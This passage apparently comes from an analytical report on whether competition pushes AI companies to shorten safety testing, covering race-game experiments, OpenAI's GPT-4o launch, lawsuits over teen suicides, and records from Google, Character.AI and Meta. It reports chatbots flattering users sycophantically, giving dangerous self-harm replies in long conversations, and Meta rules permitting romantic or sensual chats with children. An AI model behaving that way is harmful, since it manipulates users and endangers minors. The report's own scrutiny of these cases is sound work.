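Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using only the two small OpenAI models:

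| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a steady rise in recklessness would have been hard to interpret.

### Experiments that vary the competition

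Every person in the race game had exactly one rival, so the game can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, varied the competition among 192 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway. In each of 15 rounds, a student started with 100 units and could bet some or all of them in a lottery. In most versions, the lottery had a one-in-five chance of paying four times the bet, and otherwise the student lost the bet. The student who then had the most units won cash, and the others got nothing.

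The best bet is always zero. In a group of four, a student who bets less than everyone else wins whenever the other three all lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time, while the chance of winning the lottery is only 20%. Yet students bet 17.8 units on average against one rival and 36.7 against three. In groups of four that also learned the winner's total after each round, the average bet was about 50 units, and students bet more after seeing a high total.

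In the first round, students with one rival bet an average of 31 units and those with three bet 40, a difference that could easily be chance. By the last round, students with one rival had cut their average bet to 15, while those with three were still betting 44. The students with more rivals seem to have been slower to learn that the risk wasn't worth taking.

These students took risks that reduced their own chance of winning. Managers at chatbot companies who make the same mistake could cut safety tests even when a delay would do their company little harm.

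The effect of extra rivals on risk-taking may depend on how the prize is awarded. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) reports an experiment in which players could collect up to 100 boxes. Each box held a green chip, except for one with a red chip that destroyed all the others. When the player with the most green chips won the prize, players took an average of 37.7 boxes in groups of two and 51.0 in groups of eight. When each green chip was instead a ticket in a draw for the prize, the averages were 36.3 and 34.8, although theory predicted a clear increase there too. There were only six groups of eight under each rule.

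The chatbot market is more like the raffle, since several products share it. If managers behave like these players, one more competitor may add little pressure. The pressure could be much stronger where a company expects the first popular companion chatbot to keep nearly all users.

Both contest experiments compare more competition with less, whereas Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson, in *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, compared competition with none, which is closer to what critics of the industry claim. They randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not and measured how much risk each took in a card game. Competition made people more physically aroused but had no overall effect on their risk-taking. This experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, so it doesn't contradict the Norwegian result, but it is a reason not to assume that any rivalry at all makes people reckless.

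### From players to companies

None of these players had to decide whether to test a product. The race game showed them their exact risk on the screen, so choosing Safe meant going slower to reduce a risk they already knew. A company tests a chatbot because it doesn't know how dangerous the product is.

The winner of the race bears the whole setback, so players in the game can't harm anyone else by taking risks. People might be more careful if a mistake could injure a child, or less careful if somebody else would bear the consequences. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the limits of their design.

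The most robust finding, that players follow an opponent's Unsafe choice, also depends on players seeing exactly what their opponent chose, which companies often can't do. A company can see when its rival launches, but it may learn little about the rival's testing unless the rival publishes a safety report or something goes wrong. It might mistake a fast launch for a careless one and cut its own tests in response.

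A player decides alone, within two minutes, for a bonus of at most £5, whereas a company's launch may need the agreement of engineers, lawyers and executives who answer to a board. Lawyers worried about lawsuits could make a company more cautious than any of its managers would be alone. But a group can also be less careful than its members would be alone if each person assumes someone else has checked, or if their pay depends on growth.

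The setback in the game affects only the winner, comes as soon as the race ends and takes exactly what that player earned. Legal liability differs in all three respects. Families can sue a company even if its chatbot came last in the market, the case may take years, and the damages may be far more or far less than the product earned.

Finally, the race game was a single anonymous encounter of about nine rounds. A company that releases a harmful chatbot faces the same parents and regulators at its next launch, so it has a reason to be careful that the players lacked. It can also repair a chatbot after release, which may tempt it to launch early, but the game did not allow repairs. An experiment closer to the dispute would give only some players a rival, let players pay for a test before each of several launches, and make a third person bear part of the harm.

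## What employees, witnesses and company policies say about testing before launch

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, one day before Google was due to present its own new models. OpenAI's staff had run the tests for catastrophic risk in a single week, and people who knew about the rushed testing later complained to journalists. Families who blame ChatGPT for a death or an injury now cite the one-week testing period in court. The witnesses in this section worked on a real product or sat on the board of the company that sold it, unlike the players in the experiments, so some of them can speak about managers' reasons.

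### One week of tests

Most of the evidence about the week of testing before GPT-4o's launch comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the launch, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said the safety team was under pressure to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. GPT-4o was the first big trial of the company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on catastrophic risks. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, although some employees objected. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before the testing began.

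OpenAI did not dispute the timetable. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She added that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

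The team member also explained how they had managed it. In April he warned senior managers, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, that time would be short. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Staff also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time.

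This plan makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI expected to have some version it could launch whatever the tests found. But it also means the launch date was fixed and the testing had to fit around it. The people told to expect a rush were the ones who had to read the results, and money and rehearsal do little to speed up that work.

Nobody quoted in the Post's report blamed a rival. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, had seen "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left in February 2024, so he was describing a pattern from before GPT-4o. These accounts don't show that competition was the cause, because a company without competitors also has products to sell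 and deadlines to meet.

An OpenAI representative confirmed the one-week figure for testing, so it doesn't depend on the employees who complained to a newspaper. Whether a week was too short is a matter of opinion, and even those employees had expected the model to pass. They were not a random sample of the staff, since people who thought a week was enough had less reason to contact a newspaper. But the silence of other employees is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because many had signed confidentiality agreements. In June 2024 several current and former employees published a letter asking AI companies to release staff from such agreements.

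### What the Raine family alleges

The claims about Google and about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, come from a lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Adam, a Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with GPT-4o about his distress.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman learned when Google would present its new Gemini model and moved the launch of GPT-4o from later in the year to the day before. It alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming. It also accuses up to ten unnamed investors of pressing for an early release to meet "financial and/or competitive objectives".

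If the allegations about Altman are true, they come very close to what critics need to show, which is a manager who cut testing because of a rival. But the lawyers name no witness and cite no document for them. They make every allegation beyond the parents' own experience "upon information and belief", the usual formula for things a party believes but can't vouch for personally. Much of their other material about the launch matches the Post's report, and in places they go further than the Post did:

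| The Post's report | The Raines' lawyers |
|---|---|
| Testers did the preparedness evaluations in one week. | OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. |
| OpenAI's leaders set the date, and employees complained about the schedule. | Altman chose the date because of Google and overruled staff who wanted more time. |
| Managers agreed to launch an earlier, tested version if necessary. | Their account of the launch leaves this out. |
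| Saunders left three months before the launch and described an earlier pattern. | They present his remark as a revelation that followed the rushed launch. |

Other plaintiffs have since repeated the allegation. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* on behalf of Michael Lines, a 34-year-old who survived a suicide attempt, alleges in almost the same words that Altman overruled his safety team. It quotes the same remark about the party but cites no new witness to the launch.

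OpenAI has responded mainly by denying that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family's original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

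A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, so the number of recommendations doesn't show that it was safe. OpenAI could have tested too little and still win on causation, so a win would not show that its testing was adequate. Eleven months passed between the launch and Adam's death, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in that period, when it could have run any test it had skipped. A rushed week therefore explains a fault on launch day much better than it explains the same fault the following spring.

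The Raines' lawyers have a second theory, which is less about rushed testing. Until May 2024, they say, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before the launch, the company published new instructions that the model should give people in distress space to feel heard and should not "change or quit the conversation". It should also encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. In February 2025, the lawyers allege, OpenAI also took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. They say the rush left the instructions contradictory, but their main explanation is that OpenAI wanted people to keep talking, the motive Torney described to the Senate. If they are right about that, a longer test might only have confirmed that the model was following its instructions.

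No jury has heard these claims yet. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge joined the Raines' suit with eleven others and paused them all until another judge could take charge (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. Only two of the eight suits described in the original request to join the cases concern minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By August, the new judge had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

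### Was there a child-safety test to cut short?

The tests that OpenAI rushed through in a week were for catastrophic risks. Even with another month of those tests, the company would have learned almost nothing about how a chatbot might affect a sixteen-year-old who confides in it.

Much less has come out about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o for harm to children. The Raines' lawyers rely on OpenAI's August 2025 safety report for GPT-5, which also includes scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give instructions for self-harm when tested with single questions, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI tested the model in 2024 almost entirely with single questions.

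They may be right, but scores published in 2025 can't show every test OpenAI ran before the launch. The test also wasn't specific to users under 18. It does show that a model can look perfect on single questions but fail about a quarter of the time on a harder test that resembles real use. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in the spring of 2024, it almost certainly had no routine test of whether the model encouraged teenagers to depend on it. The best evidence is a May 2025 statement about a different problem, in which OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance but that this work had not "yet become part of the deployment process". Delaying the launch would not by itself have created such a test.

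Competition might still be to blame if managers had employees build features instead of writing new tests. None of the employees who spoke about GPT-4o's launch has said publicly that this happened.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to test its most powerful models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, according to *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, City AM's summary of the report. One current tester called the new schedule reckless. OpenAI answered that safety was still a priority and pointed to automated tools and to tests on nearly final versions of its models.

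Nine months earlier, Held had promised more time for testing after the short testing schedule for GPT-4o. If the testers' account is accurate, the company did not keep that promise for long, and GPT-4o was not the only model it tested on a short schedule.

The comparison between months and days exaggerates the change, though, because it measures time rather than the amount of testing done. By 2025 OpenAI could run in an afternoon many checks that people had once done by hand, and it had two more years of prompts that had exposed problems in earlier models. But a more capable model can do more things that need checking, and tests on a nearly final version can miss the effects of late changes.

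The dates fit the claim about competition, since ChatGPT had far fewer serious rivals in early 2023 than in 2025. They also fit other explanations, because OpenAI had become a much larger business, it released models more often, and each new model differed less from the one before. City AM attributed the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The only person it quoted on the point was Daniel Kokotajlo, who said of the developers that "they're all in a rush". As a former OpenAI researcher, he was not describing the schedule from inside the company.

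Test periods have not shrunk steadily. SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 took 18 days from first access to final report, although the market was more crowded than in 2025. SecureBio is only one outside group with one specialty, and the testers who spoke to the Financial Times were worried mainly about risks such as biological weapons.

### The update that flattered its users

Two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days and published an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

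Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which show it to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who had talked with the model thought it "felt" slightly off. Managers had to decide whether a few people's impressions should outweigh the evaluations and A/B tests. They released the update because users had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

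OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no evaluation for it and had not told its hands-on testers to look for it, according to passages quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Joanne Jang, who ran OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company hadn't taken users' feedback into account with enough nuance. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions, which he called "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025).

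In this case OpenAI itself says that it went ahead despite its testers' doubts, whereas the story about Altman and the red team is still an allegation. An extra week of testing might have changed little, because the same evaluations would have produced the same reassuring scores. The testers might have used the time to turn a vague feeling into a list of bad replies, but only if someone had asked them to.

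OpenAI's explanation does not mention a rival or a deadline. That omission isn't conclusive, because a company explaining its own mistake might rather say that it lacked a test than that it was in a hurry. Competition could also have had an indirect effect by encouraging managers to value whatever pleases users and keeps them from leaving, though the profit from engagement could have the same effect without competition.

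Lawyers have since applied this episode to events that came before it. The Raines' complaint and Lines's both quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about the April update, which came out after Adam had died and Lines had tried to kill himself. Earlier versions may well have had the same fault, but the admission doesn't prove it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Tests for emotional reliance took longer, and OpenAI published the first scores from them that autumn.

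### Witnesses for a competitor

Some of OpenAI's former insiders testified under oath in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company, Altman and others in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and the trial opened in Oakland in April. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of the company's original commitment to safety, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

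The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell to testify on 7 May. She joined OpenAI in 2021, worked on preparing for AGI, and left in 2024 after the company closed her team. She told the jury that during her time there, OpenAI changed from a research organization into one focused on products.

Campbell's most concrete example was GPT-4, which testers had six months to test. Microsoft made the model available in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Campbell objected to the precedent, though she did not think GPT-4 itself was very dangerous. Similarly, the employees who complained about GPT-4o had expected that model to pass. A long test period doesn't guarantee much if a business partner can release the model before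 the review.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether developing AI required huge amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", as Piedmont Exedra quoted her. The question reflects OpenAI's general defence that a company has to sell products to pay for advanced research, including safety research. If that is right, a product launch isn't simply a loss for safety, but the defence doesn't explain why a particular launch needs to happen in a particular week.

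Some of Campbell's testimony helped OpenAI. She had supported Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023, because she feared that the staff would otherwise go to Microsoft, where she expected even less concern for safety. She also said that xAI probably handled safety worse than OpenAI did. This makes her more believable, since xAI belongs to the man whose lawyers had called her. It also makes OpenAI look less blameworthy, because a company can become less careful than it once was and still be more careful than its rivals.

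The jury then watched a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, who had sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until Altman's return. She accused him of encouraging a culture of lying and deceit. This is relevant to safety testing because board members can't supervise the tests if managers mislead them. But McCauley left six months before GPT-4o came out and could not have seen how OpenAI tested that model.

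Musk's lawyers chose these witnesses to help a rival of OpenAI. Nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict was a clear win for OpenAI, but the jury never had to decide whether to believe what Campbell and McCauley had said about safety.

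### The states go to court

Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The state accused the company and Altman of hiding serious risks and suppressing warnings from staff (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In the same month, 42 state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI in a joint investigation. *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes that demand as fact-gathering and not yet an accusation.

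Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to the Platformer newsletter's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, built it to win users' trust by agreeing with them and imitating empathy, and collected children's data without proper consent. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product, and some also want limits on self-improving AI.

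These suits cover more than testing. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarize the states' accusation about testing as OpenAI "hurtling from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing". The states cite whistleblowers and other insiders to show that OpenAI knew about the dangers. Bernard and Hendrix add that the eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages in the complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore closer to one accusation than to eight for now, although eight courts will consider the evidence separately. The attorneys general are also elected politicians who filed three weeks before the midterm elections.

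A state could win without proving anything about competition, because the main issue under consumer protection law is what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. If the company knew that its safeguards failed in long conversations and still advertised the product as safe for teenagers, it wouldn't matter how long it had tested or whether Google was about to launch something. The suits could still provide access to schedules, messages and test results that outsiders have never seen.

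OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, the version in which Common Sense Media found failures. It also said that it wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position is convenient for a defendant, but the economic models also support a common rule.

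The eight states filed their suits less than two months ago. On the same day, the group that represents Lines filed four more private suits, which it expects to join the Raines' case in San Francisco. One of these concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Florida's suit is still pending, and British Columbia filed its own in September.

Almost all this testimony is about OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot and the most outspoken former staff, so the company cannot be compared with a developer under less pressure. Too few launches are well documented to show whether OpenAI tests less when a rival is about to release something. It has since paused training twice and shelved a finished model in 2026, while its competitors kept going, so it does not always give in to the pressure.

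### Policies that mention rivals

Two developers address competition in their safety policies. These policies are more direct than most of the testimony because the companies chose the wording themselves and were not answering a hostile lawyer's questions.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the same month as the Financial Times report. The new version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable and dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer, to avoid a race to the bottom.

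In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped an unconditional promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, it had promised to hold back or stop training models if it could not make them safe enough. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

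Gan's model offers some support for this reasoning, because in it one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. But a company that simply wanted to keep going would say the same thing. In either case, two leading developers have said publicly that how much they sacrifice for safety depends partly on what their rivals do, which is stronger evidence of motive than a launch date one day before Google's.

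But this evidence concerns safeguards and pauses, and neither clause allows a company to test less. A clause that permits lower safeguards also doesn't show that any company has lowered them. Both policies deal with catastrophic risks, for which the argument makes some sense. If one company has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a second company's restraint may prevent little further harm.

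The argument is much weaker when it comes to children. A rival's dangerous chatbot doesn't make OpenAI's safer for the teenagers who use it, and each child OpenAI's chatbot harms adds to the total. A company could argue that strict safeguards drive teenagers to a laxer competitor, where they are worse off. That would harm only the teenagers who switch, and there is no indication in the testimony or the policies of how many would.

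## What company records show about decisions on products used by children

The lawsuits over GPT-4o focus on how long OpenAI tested it. Records from Google, Character.AI and Meta offer evidence about whether managers knew that a chatbot could harm children and released it anyway because of competition. The length of testing can't show that, since a company can test for months and ignore the results. Most of these records are public only because parents or states sued, and lawyers on one side chose which passages to quote.

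### The chatbot Google held back

In 2020 Google had a chatbot called Meena, later renamed LaMDA, developed by a team under the engineer Daniel De Freitas. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind today's language models, wanted the public to use it. They asked Google for a public demonstration and for the chatbot to be added to Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, according to Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims*. Managers stalled and the two engineers quit, according to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

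The best evidence of Google's reasons is newspaper reporting quoted in a later lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024). The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Google had rejected Meena because it "didn't meet the company's AI principles around safety and fairness". The Journal reported that executives had turned the pair down several times, at least once for the same reasons.

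Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in November 2021 and founded Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. It opened to the public on 16 September 2022, two and a half months before ChatGPT. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General, quotes an April 2023 interview in which Shazeer explained why Google had not released LaMDA. He said large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and weigh the risks against the possible gains. He said a start-up could move faster, so the plan was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can".

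Shazeer's explanation matches the economic models. A start-up has no famous name or large existing business to lose in a scandal, so it will release the same product with fewer precautions than a large company would, even if its managers care just as much about safety.

Google's caution didn't last. At the start of February 2023, Fortune (2023) still described Google as more careful than OpenAI about who could use its models, despite growing pressure to compete with Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Later that month, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot built on LaMDA. Google may have made the technology safer in the meantime, but after holding back for two years, it announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

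Google and the US Justice Department disagree about whether safety was the reason for the delay. When the department took Google to trial over its dominance in search, Google's executives testified that the company had gone slowly because the technology was powerful and dangerous. The department argued that Google had been far ahead and had held back to protect its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023). In the department's view, Google's speed once Microsoft entered the race showed that it could have released its tools earlier.

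If the executives are right, competition weakened a useful restraint, while if the Justice Department is right, the restraint was mostly a by-product of market power and competition sped up the release of a product people wanted. I suspect Google had both motives, since a cautious launch policy is easy to maintain when it also protects the main business. On either account, a rival's launch changed Google's timing. That supports part of the claim about competition, but it doesn't show that Google tested Bard less than it would have otherwise. The objections reported from inside Google concern safety and fairness in general and don't mention children.

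### What Character.AI knew about its young users

Character.AI had good reason to expect children to use its app. Its characters, many of them made by users, included figures from *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. The state alleges that the company tracked use by age group, with separate figures for users who said they were minors and for children under 13. The numbers are redacted in the public copy of the complaint. According to *Garcia*, the company marketed the app in app stores as suitable for children under 13 until about August 2024.

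The figures could reflect only the ages that users reported. Until late 2025, Character.AI did not check the dates of birth people entered when signing up, so it knew it had young users but not how many of its supposed adults were children.

To argue that Character.AI knew its product harmed children, and not only that children used it, Kentucky relies partly on a February 2022 research paper about LaMDA. The state alleges that the paper set out safety goals both founders had endorsed, and that the work needed to meet even the minimum goals was unfinished when Character.AI opened seven months later. The paper is better evidence than a recollection because it predates the launch and any lawsuit. However, it shows what the founders understood about such models in general, which doesn't establish what they knew about fourteen-year-olds.

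Shazeer's own remarks are more revealing about testing. In January 2023 he compared the work to chemistry in the days of alchemy, when people tried things to see what happened. He said he enjoyed being able to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". In the same interview he predicted that the product would be very helpful to people who were lonely or depressed. That prediction is not an admission of harm, but it shows that he had foreseen the users for whom careful testing would matter most. The method he described was to release the product and observe how people used it.

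The protections for minors came much later. Kentucky's complaint gives these dates:

| Date | What Character.AI had or announced |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Launch, with ages taken from whatever date of birth the user entered |
| October 2024 | A pop-up pointing to a suicide helpline when a user typed certain phrases; changes meant to show minors less suggestive content; a notice after an hour of use |
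| December 2024 | A smaller set of characters for minors, which staff were supposed to have reviewed |
| March 2025 | Reports telling parents how long a child had spent with which characters, but not what they had said |

The product had some protections before October 2024. It already carried a disclaimer, which the company revised that month, and the company's published rules banned sexual content and the glorifying of self-harm. Still, a helpline message triggered by certain phrases is old technology, and nothing in the record suggests that the company needed two years to build one.

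Character.AI announced the October protections on the day Megan Garcia sued. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, had died by suicide that February after long romantic and sexual conversations with the site's characters. Another user, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, had died in November 2023, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. According to a television investigation that Kentucky cites, Juliana had told the chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and the app did not alert her parents or get her help.

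Two Texas families filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) in December 2024. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation but said it had added safety measures over the previous year (Insurance Journal, 2025). Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the families' cases in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so no jury will decide in those cases whether the chatbots caused the deaths or what the founders knew. Kentucky sued the same week. By then Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for under-18s. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

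Both complaints claim more than their evidence supports. Kentucky says that the founders left after Google decided against releasing LaMDA, and that Google made this decision after an engineer declared the model sentient in June 2022, but by then the founders had been gone for seven months. Kentucky also quotes "too dangerous to release" as Google's view and says Shazeer publicly acknowledged it, but the interview it quotes at length includes only the remark that large companies have concerns. Garcia's lawyers allege "upon information and belief" that Google and the founders understood that the founders would have to leave to get around Google's policies. The Raines' lawyers use the same phrase for their allegation about Altman.

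### How caution moved the product

Even without those allegations, this is unusually direct evidence that caution at one company can result in a less cautious company releasing the product instead. Critics of the industry usually have to compare different products made by different people, but here the same two engineers worked on similar technology at both companies. The first company refused to release it, and the second, which had less to lose, released it ten months after it was founded.

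However, Character.AI's founders had wanted a public release for years, and they were not rushing to beat ChatGPT, which did not yet exist. In most models of races between AI developers, companies act out of fear of losing users, but here a new company entered the market. A promise among Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to slow down would not have stopped Character.AI, but a rule covering every company that offered chatbots to children could have.

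Google's restraint had some value, since nearly two years passed between its refusal and Character.AI's launch. But nobody knows what Google would have released in 2021 if it had said yes. Its product might have had protections that the start-up's lacked, in which case children would have been safer if Google had released it.

In August 2024 Google rehired both founders of Character.AI and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Shazeer helped lead work on Google's Gemini models until June 2026, when he left for OpenAI, according to AI Brief's *Noam Shazeer leaves Google for OpenAI* (2026). Character.AI said in 2025 that it had no ongoing relationship with Google. Although the deal doesn't prove that anyone planned this outcome, it gives engineers at a cautious company a reason to leave, because they can take the risk at a start-up and later sell the results to their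 old employer.

### Meta's decision to loosen its limits

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers an assistant called Meta AI and a large number of AI characters, many made by users. Like Google, it began more cautiously than its smaller competitors. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), which draws on accounts from people who worked on the chatbots, traces Meta's move away from that caution to the 2023 Defcon hackers' conference.

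Participants in a red-teaming contest at Defcon tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals', but it was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta relaxed its limits and allowed sexual content in romantic role-play, despite warnings from staff that this would expose under-age users to such content.

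Internal messages from the following months became public through a lawsuit that New Mexico filed against Meta in December 2023, shortly before Meta released its AI characters. The suit was originally about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram rather than chatbots. The state obtained employees' emails and filed some of them in court on 26 January 2026. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report republished by DZRH News, gives the dates and much of the wording.

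In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters that were under 18. He did not think such a product "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's head of global safety, agreed that her staff should push to block it.

According to a message from February, Zuckerberg thought that Meta should block explicit conversations at least for younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with under-age characters. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and presented as a matter of choice and non-censorship.

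In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the chatbots off. The AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentions work on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, feared that teenagers might use the characters mainly for sexual conversation. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" he asked in an undated email.

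Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico of picking documents selectively. He said that even these showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit characters away from younger users. That is a fair reading of the first February message. The headline about blocked "curbs" does not distinguish between two decisions. According to the documents, Zuckerberg favoured a limit on explicit talk with younger teenagers but opposed parental controls. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The line about parental controls is one employee's account of what other managers said he had decided, and would be weak evidence on its own.

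According to the Journal's sources, Zuckerberg made a similar decision later in 2024, when he vetoed a proposal to restrict companion characters to older teenagers. After more senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from characters made by users. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. In October 2025 it announced parental controls for its AI characters (Fortune, 2025). According to the message written 19 months earlier, Zuckerberg had rejected such controls. In January 2026 Meta withdrew the characters from teenagers until it had a new version.

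In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, and the judge later ordered the company to pay another $567 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The department's account of the verdicts covers the social networks but not chatbots, so the award doesn't show that a court accepted the state's reading of the chatbot messages.

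### What Meta's rules allowed

The strongest evidence of what Meta permitted is its own rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters obtained in August 2025. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules (the Reuters report appears in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*).

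Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. According to the document, the examples were not necessarily ideal or even preferable replies. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta then promised to train its chatbots not to flirt with minors or discuss self-harm with them.

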